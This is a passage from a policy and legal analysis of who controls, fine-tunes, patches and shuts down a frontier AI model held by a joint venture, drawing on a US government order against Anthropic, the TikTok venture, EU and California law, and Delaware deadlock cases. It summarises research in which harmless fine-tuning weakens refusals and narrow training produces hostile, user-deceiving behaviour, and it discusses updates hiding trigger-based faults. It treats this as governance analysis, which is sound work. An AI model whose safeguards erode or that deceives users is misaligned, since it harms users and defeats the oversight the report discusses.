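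The order is the clearest case so far of a government forcing a frontier lab to take its leading models offline, which took a few hours, though it was not designed for safety. It would have let Americans keep using a model that the government considered dangerous, and it barred some of the researchers who might have fixed it.

The effect of such an order on a joint venture would depend heavily on where the weights are. The government wrote to Anthropic because Anthropic ran the models. If a venture in the United States had its own copy, the government would have to write to the venture too. If the copy were on servers in another country, American officials could forbid further transfers and penalise the developer, but they could not switch the model off themselves. Hosted access therefore gives power to the developer's government as well as to the developer.

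A foreign partner may see this as a reason to demand the weights. The order treated companies incorporated outside the United States as foreign, so a Japanese or Albanian venture that relied on hosted access would have lost the models even if nobody had complained about its conduct. In the example, where the model earns the venture $200 million a year, 19 days offline would cost about $10 million. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the episode will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones.

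The European Union has a clearer legal basis for intervening. As RUSI explains, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow its AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the company responsible for a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a company that refuses. If the venture has fine-tuned the model, it may be unclear which owner's company is responsible.

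### Objections to outside authority

Critics of safety committees doubt that part-time members can supervise a frontier lab. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director for late October and had not named one by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

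Joint venture directors often work part time too. A committee can refuse a release without running a lab, but it needs people who can check what managers tell it. OpenAI's nonprofit can already get such people from the company, which must supply, free of charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be asking themselves for help.

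Poor information is a more serious weakness than limited time. An outside body usually learns about a danger from the company it supervises, and in the Hugging Face incident the company itself was slow to understand what was happening. One remedy is to require the body's approval before a release, so that managers have to present their evidence first. This works well for a new model, but less well for one that the venture changes every month. Another remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. Those evaluators would see what the developer does, but not what a venture does with its own copy unless the partner also let them in.

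An outside body may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident it fails to prevent but will rarely notice the benefits lost when it stops a useful model. A stop that expires after a few weeks unless the body renews it would limit this loss. It would also suit dangers that engineers can repair, but not those built into the model's abilities.

Developers worry most that a government would misuse this power for political ends. The June order came from a government that was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them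 to. Governments can also have money at stake. Hof (2026) notes in *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* that OpenAI reportedly floated giving the American government 5% of the company while that government was regulating it. If a government owned part of a lab, an official who could shut down that lab's rivals would have a conflict of interest much like a developer's.

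None of this proves that the order was political, since the government may have believed the danger was real, but it does show that little would have stopped a political order. In its statement on the order, Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against favouritism. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, also wants Congress to pass a law on AI, so that officials have less room to improvise.

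A law of this kind would need published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. The appeal has to be quick because a model soon loses its value. Legion Legaltech had sued only a week before the government withdrew the June order, and a longer ban could have ruined a venture with a single product before any court decided whether the ban was legal.

Owners who do not want to wait for a law could sign a contract giving an independent supervisor the right to stop the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as a step between voluntary disclosure and legislation. It would keep politicians out of the decision. But if only the two owners signed the contract, they could agree to cancel it as soon as the supervisor became expensive. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to be a party to the contract, with a right to refuse any change.

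## Who may fine-tune the model and who supplies its safety updates

The venture will probably want to fine-tune its model within weeks, long before anyone considers shutting it down, so the three views first lead to different decisions about fine-tuning. If owning the model gives the venture control, its managers can retrain it for their customers without asking anyone. A developer that has licensed the model to the venture can insist on approving each new version. An outside safety body would also want to see the new version, because its test results for the original may no longer apply. How far the developer or an outsider should be able to interfere depends largely on how badly a well-meant change can damage a model.

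### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce errors on new examples, and the model's refusals depend on those same weights. If the venture trains the model on insurance claims, the process optimizes only for accuracy on claims, so it may also change some of the weights behind the refusals.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) demonstrates this with two small open-weight models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Researchers fine-tuned them on harmless material for three tasks, which were solving school maths problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and writing computer code. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get harmful answers that work, rose in both models. It rose further when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the training data. The paper treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting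 and tests methods that help a model keep old lessons while it learns new ones, so a careful venture may be able to limit the damage.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. In at least one of those studies, researchers had searched for the harmless examples that did the most damage, so it would probably take more examples to do the same damage if a company chose its data for business reasons. But the company would get no warning, because software that screens training data for toxic content would find nothing to remove.

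The company might not notice the damage either. *SPQR* (2025), a set of tests for models that generate images, found that harmless fine-tuning often brought back harmful behaviour in a model that still followed instructions as well as before, or better. A venture that checked only whether customers liked the results would conclude that the fine-tuning had gone well.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class, so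 the model seems to have learned something about deceiving users as well as about code. Few ventures would train on such examples deliberately, but one that used a customer's old software as training data could include some by accident.

Most of these experiments used much weaker models than a developer would bring to a venture in late 2026, and the effect on current models may be smaller or larger. The results still give the owners good reason to repeat the safety tests on every new version, since inspecting the training data is not enough. The developer is better placed to test for general dangers, such as help with weapons, because it already has the tests and the original model's results. This supports giving the developer a right to test each version, but it is a weaker argument for a veto, which a developer that competes with the venture could use to hold back a good product.

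### The American TikTok venture

TikTok's American business is the closest public example of a joint venture that retrains a system its developer still owns. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of the business or face a ban on the app. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence which videos they saw. On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, took over part of the business.

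The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and smaller investors hold the rest. Most of the seven directors are American, but one is Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business.

| Task | Who does it |
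|---|---|
| Owning the recommendation algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm on American data | The venture |
| Hosting the algorithm and the data | Oracle |
| Reviewing the source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Setting the rules on content | The venture |
| Running advertising, marketing and online shopping | ByteDance's American companies |
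| Writing new code and security patches | Not disclosed; critics say ByteDance |

The choice of a licence had little to do with safety. An outright sale of the algorithm would have needed Beijing's approval, according to Gordon (2026) in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. He also cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its American profits for the technology. If the venture made $1 billion before a 50% fee and paid out everything it earned, ByteDance would receive $500 million as licensor and about $100 million as a shareholder, which is about 60% of the profit with 19.9% of the shares. A developer can therefore give up most of its votes and still have the largest financial interest in how its technology performs.

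The TikTok case is good evidence of how owners who distrust each other divide the work of retraining, but poor evidence of how dangerous it is to retrain a frontier model. TikTok's algorithm ranks existing videos by predicting which ones a person will want to see, based on what that person has watched, followed and commented on. A frontier model writes text and code and can carry out tasks. A bad recommendation algorithm can spread propaganda, but it cannot explain how to make a pathogen. Retraining is also more routine for TikTok, because its algorithm has to keep up with constantly changing tastes, while a frontier model is useful without any fine-tuning by the venture.

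### An urgent patch from a supplier the venture distrusts

The venture offered to review the source code and retrain the algorithm as safeguards against manipulation by ByteDance. On 29 May 2026, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, to ask whether either safeguard could work.

A Justice Department official said in a 2024 court filing that TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines of code, and that Oracle had expected a review to take three years. Reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code. The department was defending the law that forced the sale, so it had reason to stress how difficult a review would be. But the three-year estimate was Oracle's, and Oracle now helps the venture review the code.

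Markey also doubted that reviewers could tell a malicious feature from a commercial one. A recommendation algorithm consists of code that promotes some videos over others, and a small change in the ranking could serve either advertisers or a government.

His third objection matters most for safety updates. Suppose ByteDance sends an update it calls an urgent security patch. If the venture installs the patch at once, it may let in hidden code that manipulates the algorithm, but if it reviews the patch thoroughly first, attackers can use the security hole in the meantime. Markey asked whether the venture could install critical patches before finishing a review, and what would protect users if it did.

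For ordinary software, the dilemma is less severe than his figures suggest. A patch may change only a few hundred lines, and engineers can compare the two versions and read what changed, although they need to understand the surrounding code. They can also switch off the vulnerable feature while they review the patch.

Safety updates to a frontier model are especially hard to check. If the developer makes an update by training the model further, the venture may receive a file in which billions of numbers have changed slightly, and nobody can interpret those changes. The venture can test the new version, but its tests will probably miss a fault that appears only in response to a trigger the testers do not know. A filter outside the model is easier to accept from a supplier the venture distrusts. If the filter can only block answers and has no network connection, the worst it can do is block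 too many or too few.

Retraining does not necessarily remove what a supplier has put into a model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on a set of face images and then shown an unrelated picture. It responded by describing a skydiving scene that was not there. Another AI model scored the answer 95 for misalignment, with higher scores being worse. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer to the same question scored 55 and was still judgmental and full of stereotypes. A single example is weak evidence, but it illustrates why Markey wanted to know whether the venture would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts of it.

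### How independent the TikTok venture is

The venture had described its safeguards to the White House in a letter of 6 March 2026, before Markey wrote. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quotes the letter at length. The venture's general counsel wrote in the letter that the venture was independent of ByteDance, that it was retraining the algorithm on American data, and that ByteDance's staff and systems could not directly access or retrieve that data. The quoted passages leave open whether ByteDance handed over its code once or continues to supply it.

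A lawsuit disputes much of this account. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), two investors asked a federal appeals court to let a former ByteDance employee join their case under a pseudonym. The proposed petition alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's engineers to maintain and develop it. It also alleges that the two companies share AI models and jointly approve new features, such as one that collects users' precise locations. The people making these allegations have interests of their own. The investors hold shares in the parent companies of YouTube and Instagram, and the former employee lost his job in the reorganisation.

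Both accounts of data access could be true. The letter rules out direct access by ByteDance, while the petition alleges that the venture's own data scientists work out searches with ByteDance's staff, run them, and often send back the results. Owners of any venture could have the same misunderstanding about a fine-tuned model, because banning the developer from accessing the training data does not stop it from receiving test results, error reports or summaries based on that data.

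The strongest evidence that the venture depends on ByteDance is TikTok's own statement to the same court in May 2024 that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. TikTok may have exaggerated, because it was trying to have the law struck down. The venture also grew out of an existing TikTok unit in the United States, so it started with staff who had some familiarity with the system. Still, a partner that takes over a developer's model should expect to need the developer's staff for some time, even if the contract says the two are independent.

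The 2024 law forbids cooperation between the American business and ByteDance over "the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". Markey thinks the licence violates the purpose of that rule, if not its wording. *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, goes further and says the deal probably violates the law, although President Trump had determined that it complied. Read strictly, the law would bar ByteDance from supplying safety updates, so the venture would have to write its own. That would remove the danger of a malicious patch from ByteDance, but security holes would stay open longer if the venture's engineers did not yet know the code.

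It is unclear who would win a dispute over an update. *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026) says that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's technology. It cites no source for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the venture's stated duty to test and update the algorithm, unless the venture has a power that Oracle lacks. The answer should be in the licence. Law360's *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (2025) predicted before the deal closed that its success would depend on who owned and controlled the algorithm and source code. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Must Demand the Full Details of the TikTok Deal* urges Congress to obtain the legal and commercial terms, which the parties have not published.

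### Who owns a fine-tuned version

In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel considered whether the retrained TikTok was still ByteDance's product. A 2022 law had banned from government devices both TikTok and any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or a company it owned. The office concluded that ByteDance had not developed the current American version, because the venture was revising the app's most critical software component. It also interpreted "owned" to mean holding a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9% stake in the venture did not count as ownership. On 10 August the White House budget director relied on that opinion to lift the ban (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

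The opinion helps a venture that wants regulators to treat a retrained model as its own. But the office took its facts from the venture's letter and did not say how much retraining is enough. In August, Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still counted TikTok among platforms with Chinese ties. Its definition includes platforms whose technology, such as their algorithms, has ties to China, so retraining on American data matters less under that definition.

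Neither document makes the venture the owner of the algorithm. ByteDance still owns the underlying intellectual property, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel was interpreting a law about government devices, but a court deciding a property dispute would look at the licence.

If a developer has assigned its model to the venture, the fine-tuned version normally belongs to the venture too. The developer cannot demand a copy of the improvements unless it reserved that right.

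Ownership is less clear under a licence and can depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights and produces a single new file that contains both the developer's work and the venture's, and nobody can separate the two by inspecting it. The venture may own what it added, but it cannot sell the file without also passing on the developer's secrets.

A common alternative called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the two apart. It leaves a table of original weights, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, A and B. The model then uses

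W′ = W + BA

in place of W. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B might have 10,000 rows and 128 columns, and A the reverse, so together they contain 2.56 million numbers, or less than 3% as many. The venture can store these numbers in a file of its own, called an adapter, and a contract can easily say that the venture owns it. But the adapter is of little use without W. If the licence ends, the venture keeps its improvements and has nothing to run them on.

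Chae and colleagues point out that ordinary open-source licences were written for software and do not make clear how far their terms extend. A fine-tuned model might count as a derivative of the original, and so might a model trained on the original's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's answers) under the permissive MIT licence, but the licences of the models it started from also apply. A venture that fine-tunes a licensed model should likewise expect the developer's restrictions to apply to each new version. Microsoft's licence covers the code for fine-tuning OpenAI's models, but the public terms do not specify who owns the results.

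### Who answers for it under EU law

Safety law can apply to a company whether or not it owns the model. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model's training. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

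Suppose the developer's model has 500 billion parameters and learned from 40 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so the developer used about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A third of that is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the venture fine-tunes the whole model once on a billion tokens of customer data, it uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 13,000 times too few to make it a provider. It would have to train on more than 13 trillion tokens to become one.

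The venture needs the developer's figure for this calculation. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for the most powerful models at a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. In the example, that is a twelfth of the real threshold, but still far more than an ordinary fine-tuning run would use.

The test measures how much computation went into a change, not how dangerous the change is. Small sets of harmless examples have damaged safeguards in experiments. One pass over a hundred such examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the threshold is more than 200 million times higher. The Commission describes the threshold as indicative, so it could treat an unusual case differently, but a venture that weakens a model's safeguards by accident will almost never become the model's provider. If it does, its documentation duties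 as a provider cover only the modification.

The venture may also have duties that depend on what it builds with the model, because the AI Act separately regulates high-risk systems, such as recruitment software that sorts job applications. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, can become the system's provider, regardless of how much computing power it used. A venture that sells a general chatbot would usually fall outside these rules, even if the chatbot had lost more of its safeguards than the recruitment software.

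Liability for injuries follows a different test. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer can remain liable for a defect caused by its own updates or by the lack of a safety update that was within its control. An injured person could therefore argue that a developer hosting the model should have repaired the fault, but that argument is harder to make if the venture runs a copy that the developer cannot reach.

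### California's rules on modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example is just above that threshold. Its developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of companies they control or that control them, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

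The total of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning, so the venture's version is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has itself used or intends to use. The venture in the example used only 3 × 10²¹ operations, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The original developer has to report on the model it releases, and handing the weights to the venture probably counts as a release. If the venture then fine-tunes the model on its own and weakens its safeguards, possibly nobody has to report on the new version.

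The owners could not rely on their shareholdings to close this gap. An equally owned venture would probably not count as the developer's affiliate. Even if it did, the law adds up affiliates' revenue to decide whether a developer is large, but does not treat one affiliate's work as another's.

The gaps in both laws are a reason to let someone outside the venture examine a fine-tuned model, but a weaker reason to examine every change. Thousands of companies fine-tune models for modest uses such as sorting invoices, and a regulator that reviewed every model would have little time for the dangerous ones. A requirement to repeat a short set of safety tests, with an outside review only if the results get worse, would target the risk better than a count of operations. This would work only if the venture ran the tests honestly, or if the developer or an evaluator ran them.

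### When the developer's patches no longer fit

Each time the venture fine-tunes its own copy of the model, the developer's safety updates become less likely to work on that copy. The problem is more serious for some kinds of update than for others.

A filter or monitor will usually still work, because it examines the model's inputs and outputs. It may need new settings, since the venture's model might word a dangerous answer differently or give it in another language.

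A repaired set of weights replaces the old file completely. Installing it removes the danger but also the venture's fine-tuning, which the venture then has to repeat on the new version. This is fairly easy if the venture has kept its data and training code. A venture that has fine-tuned one version on top of another for two years, with several teams and incomplete records, may not be able to reproduce its improvements.

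The developer could instead send only the change it made, as a table of numbers to add to the weights. This is quick, and the venture keeps its fine-tuning. But the developer calculated those numbers for its own version, so they may repair only part of the fault or damage something else when added to weights that fine-tuning has changed. An adapter that the venture made for the old weights may also work badly with the repaired ones.

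Even a well-run venture will deliver repairs later than the developer does. Suppose the developer repairs the weights four times a year, and the venture needs three weeks each time to repeat its fine-tuning, test the result and install it. The venture's customers then spend 12 weeks of the year using a model with a known fault. The developer's customers, who use the hosted version, get each repair on the first day. The venture could close the gap by serving the repaired model without the venture's fine-tuning for those three weeks, but some customers may depend on that fine-tuning.

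The developer has less reason to help as the venture's version becomes more different from its own. Its engineers would have to study a model they did not make, using data that the venture may not want to share, and a mistake could make the developer partly responsible for an accident. The developer may also stop supporting old versions for commercial reasons, or a government may forbid it to help, as happened with the chipmaker AMD and its venture in China.

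The case for the venture controlling the model it owns is strongest if the venture can maintain the model itself, with its own safety engineers, the model's training records and a working set of tests. A $600 million model does not include any of these unless the owners pay for them. Without them, the venture will eventually have to choose between keeping its own version, with a fault that the developer has fixed, and taking the developer's version, without the improvements the venture's customers are paying for.

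## Who can shut the model down when the owners disagree

A venture that finds a dangerous fault in its fine-tuned model may have to take the model offline until it fixes the fault. Unless one owner has a separate right to stop the model, the board makes that decision, and the board of an equally owned venture may deadlock.

### Why a tied vote keeps the model running

In the example with two equal owners, a motion to shut the model down fails if the developer's three directors vote for it and the partner's three vote against it. The model keeps running because stopping it requires a decision, even though the directors have not decided that it is safe enough to run. Lawyers call this a deadlock, meaning that the owners or directors are evenly split and the venture cannot decide.

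A shareholder vote would not settle the disagreement, because each owner has half the shares and most shareholder decisions need a majority of the shares present under section 216 of the Delaware Code, *Quorum and required vote*.

Attendance can change the result. Unless the company's own rules differ, the Delaware Code requires more than half of the directors for a valid meeting, which here means four of the six. If one of the partner's directors misses the meeting, the developer's side wins by three votes to two. If all three stay away, the developer's directors cannot hold a valid meeting. Many ventures require at least one director from each side to attend, which makes an accidental majority less likely but still lets either side block a meeting by staying away.

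If stopping the model requires a board vote, a tie leaves it running, so the developer needs the partner's consent to stop it. The owners can reverse this by requiring a vote to keep the model running. Suppose their agreement lets the model run for 90 days at a time, and the board must vote to renew the permission. If the six directors split three to three, the renewal fails and the model has to stop, so the partner needs the developer's consent to continue. Since a danger can appear long before the 90 days are over, the agreement could also let either owner suspend the permission with a written warning until the board votes to restore it.

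Either rule favours the owner who is content with how things are. *Haley v. Talcott* (Strine, 2004), a Delaware case, concerned a limited liability company whose two equal owners had fallen out. The company owned the land under a restaurant that belonged to Talcott alone. Haley wanted to end the restaurant's expired lease and sell the land, which was worth about $1.8 million, but he had only half the votes, so the restaurant stayed, paying $6,000 a month. Strine, the judge, described this as a "residual, inertial status quo" that benefited only Talcott. A partner that wanted to keep selling a faulty model would be in the same position as Talcott and would only need to keep voting against shutting it down.

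### What a Delaware court can do

If the deadlock continues, an owner can go to the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes. The remedies depend on the type of company.

| Remedy | Type of venture | What the owner must show | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian (General Corporation Law, section 226) | Any corporation | The shareholders cannot elect new directors, or a split board threatens the business with irreparable injury | It normally stays in service while the custodian helps run the company |
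| Dissolution (General Corporation Law, section 273) | A corporation with two 50% shareholders | The two cannot agree on whether to end the venture and dispose of its assets | The venture sells it or gives it to one of the owners |
| Dissolution (Limited Liability Company Act, section 18-802) | A limited liability company | The company cannot reasonably carry on its business as its agreement provides | The same |

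A custodian is an outsider whom the court puts in charge of some or all of a solvent company's decisions. An owner can get one more easily by showing that the shareholders have failed to elect new directors, because it then doesn't have to prove any injury. But that failure may never occur in a joint venture, where each owner can usually fill its own seats without the other's votes. In that case, the developer would have to show that the split on the board is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business.

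This test does not suit a safety dispute well, because it concerns injury to the venture's business, not to the public. A model that helps users build weapons may be earning the venture a lot of money. The developer would have to argue that an accident would ruin the venture. *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017) gives that argument some support. The Delaware Supreme Court majority said that a profitable company can meet the test, and accepted that harm to reputation, goodwill, customer relationships and staff morale counts. In that case, though, staff were already leaving and customers had already complained. A developer would usually be asking the court to act on an accident that has not happened and that the partner thinks is unlikely.

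The model may keep running even if the court appoints a custodian. Section 226 of the Delaware Code, *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021), directs the custodian "to continue the business of the corporation" unless the court orders otherwise. A developer that wants the model offline should therefore ask for an order that expressly lets the custodian suspend it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022), a guide by a Delaware law firm, adds that the deadlock must generally have lasted a significant time and that milder remedies must be unable to resolve it, which makes a custodian a poor remedy for an emergency.

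Under Section 273, either owner can petition to end the venture without proving that the other did anything wrong. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Grants Dissolution of 50/50 Joint Venture* (2018) calls this a no-fault business divorce. The petition must include a plan for ending the venture. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* gives the owners three months to agree on a plan and a year from the filing to carry it out. If they miss either deadline, the court may dissolve the company and appoint someone to dispose of its assets. The owners can exclude this remedy in the company's charter or in a written agreement.

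The court can also refuse to dissolve a joint venture, as it did in August 2025 with two corporations, M7 Energy Development and Convergent Innovation Technology Holdings, in a 2024 case. The judge wrote that "the petitioners have more work to do," according to the blog post *Chancery Explains Nuances of § 273 Dissolution Requirements* (2025).

For limited liability companies, section 18-802 of the Delaware Code, *Judicial dissolution* (2024), sets only the general test in the table. In *Haley*, Strine treated a company split evenly between two owners much like a section 273 corporation. In another case, he wrote that the court will order dissolution when two equal owners must agree on everything but cannot, and their agreement gives them no way to break the deadlock.

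A court may decline to dissolve a company if the owners' agreement gives them a fair way out. Haley could have sold his half to Talcott at an independently assessed price, but he would still have been liable for the company's whole mortgage, so Strine ordered dissolution. The developer could make a similar complaint if it remained liable for accidents caused by the model after selling its shares.

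These cases take months even when nobody disputes the main facts. GR Burgr was an equally owned company set up to develop a celebrity chef's burger restaurants. One owner asked the court on 13 December 2016 to decide the case without a trial, and the court ordered dissolution on 25 August 2017, according to Holland & Knight's *Hamburger Hell for a Celebrity Chef* (2017).

Dissolving the venture does not shut down its model. The model is probably the venture's most valuable asset, so whoever winds up the company will try to sell it for a good price, and the buyer may have fewer safety engineers than either owner. A developer that wants the model deleted might have to buy it first, or persuade a court to attach conditions to the sale.

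### TransPerfect

*Shawe v. Elting* shows how far a Delaware court will go to end a deadlock. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. Elting held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and his mother held one, which the court found he treated as his own. Elting and Shawe were the company's only directors and its co-chief executives. Neither could legally decide major matters alone, but each had enough practical control to obstruct the other.

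Both used that power to bargain. New York Business Divorce's *Locked in Corporate Hell* (2015) describes how each demanded concessions before agreeing to the other's proposals on hiring, acquisitions or payments to the owners. The court called this "mutual hostaging". Acquisitions had usually provided between 16.5% and 20% of annual revenue, and the company made none after 2013.

Elting asked the court in May 2014 to appoint a custodian to sell the company. After a six-day trial, the court tried mediation, which failed. In August 2015 it ordered a sale and made the custodian a third director in the meantime. The judge had considered appointing a custodian whose only role was to break ties, but thought this might involve the court in the company's affairs for decades. A court is therefore unlikely to provide owners with a permanent tie-breaker for safety decisions.

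The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale in February 2017, with one judge dissenting. Shawe's main argument was that the law did not allow the forced sale of a solvent company. The majority held that he had raised it too late and that it was wrong in any case. *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), a law review article named after the case, argues that the court interpreted irreparable harm too broadly. If a later court agreed, a developer would find it even harder to get a custodian before an accident.

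Shawe, who had fought the sale, won the auction. In *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018), Bouchard approved a deal that gave Elting about $287 million after tax for her shares. She objected, preferring a slightly higher offer from the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor. The Supreme Court affirmed Bouchard's decision on 3 May 2018 (Fox Rothschild, *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2018), almost four years after Elting filed her petition.

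A developer that sues to separate from a careless partner could also end up selling to that partner. Outside bidders may not offer much competition. The custodian valued the competitor's offers below face value, partly because Shawe might sue. Buyers of an AI venture would have a similar worry if they needed the developer to license the model or supply new versions. The developer would then have the advantage in the auction and might buy out its partner cheaply.

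### Danone and Wahaha

The dispute between the French food company Danone and the Chinese drinks company Wahaha is a closer parallel to a contributed model, because it concerned an intangible asset that one owner had promised as capital. When they formed their first joint ventures in 1996, Wahaha contributed its trademark, for which it had obtained a valuation of 100 million yuan. The other side contributed 500 million yuan in cash, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Danone v. Wahaha and the China Joint Venture Lessons To Be Learned*.

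China's Trademark Office refused to register the transfer because it considered a state-owned company's trademark to be state property. In May 1999 the owners signed an exclusive licence instead, and filed only a shortened version with the office. They did not end the venture or revalue Wahaha's contribution. The venture grew for years using a trademark it did not own, even though it had counted that trademark as capital.

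Danone accused Wahaha in April 2007 of setting up separate companies to sell competing drinks under the same name. That June, Wahaha asked for arbitration to end the 1996 transfer agreement. On 10 December the Hangzhou Arbitration Commission ruled that the trademark belonged to Wahaha, according to Xinhua's *Danone to appeal after losing trademark dispute against Wahaha* (2007). Just Food reported that the commission ruled this way because Danone's time to bring its claim had expired. A Hangzhou court later rejected Danone's appeal, according to *Hangzhou Court Rejects Danone Appeal* from China's intellectual property office (CNIPA).

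Wahaha therefore had the legal right to the trademark, although Danone maintained that only the joint ventures could use it. Wahaha also had practical control. Danone owned 51% of the ventures but could not stop the separate companies from selling drinks, which it said was costing it $25 million a month. By August 2008 the two sides had started at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries, according to ciplawyer.cn's *Wahaha gets latest laugh in trademark case ruling* (2008). They settled in September 2009, when Danone agreed to sell its stake to its Chinese partners.

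Contributing a model could fail in the same way. The copyright the developer assigns may not exist, or a government may refuse to approve the transfer, as Beijing could have done with an outright sale of TikTok's algorithm. If the owners then sign a licence as a quick replacement, they may not think about who can order a shutdown until they quarrel. The venture would also depend more heavily on its own contracts than it would with a trademark, because no public register records who owns a set of weights in the way the Trademark Office could record who owned the name.

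### Arm China

Even a clear vote may not be enough. Arm China is a joint venture that distributes technology from Arm, a British chip designer owned by SoftBank. In June 2020 Arm held 49% of the venture, and investors led by the Chinese firm Hopu held the rest, according to Caixin (2020). Both sides agreed that the chief executive, Allen Wu, should go, and the board voted to remove him after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest.

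Wu refused to leave. He kept the company seal, a stamp that authorises official documents in China, so he could still act in the company's name, according to TechNode's *Arm China regain control of China entity dismissing Allen Wu* (2022). Although the board had the legal right to replace him, he had practical control of the company. Under Wu, the venture brought lawsuits aimed at keeping him in power (South China Morning Post, *UK chip giant Arm's battle over ousting China CEO escalates*). Ye (2022) reported for Reuters that his refusal also made it harder for Arm to audit the venture's accounts before selling shares to the public.

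The stand-off lasted until April 2022. The board voted unanimously for two new chief executives, and Arm (2022) announced that the authorities in Shenzhen had accepted one of them as the company's legal representative. This change in the official register appears to have mattered more than the vote. According to Pan's *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO*, Shenzhen also issued a new business licence and a new seal, which made the seal Wu held useless.

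Wu kept some control even then. Employees loyal to him still ran the venture's website and social media accounts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Ousted Arm China CEO refuses to go after being fired again*. The Wire China reported that in 2023 he still owned about 17% of the venture through holding companies and was still suing it.

The administrator account for the servers that run the model is the closest thing an AI venture has to a company seal. An executive with the only working password could ignore a valid order to stop the model, and no government office could issue a new password. The company that rents out the servers might be able to cut them off, but it would want proof of who spoke for the venture. This is a good reason to give several people the technical means to stop the model, even if only the board may order it.

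### How fast a model may need to stop

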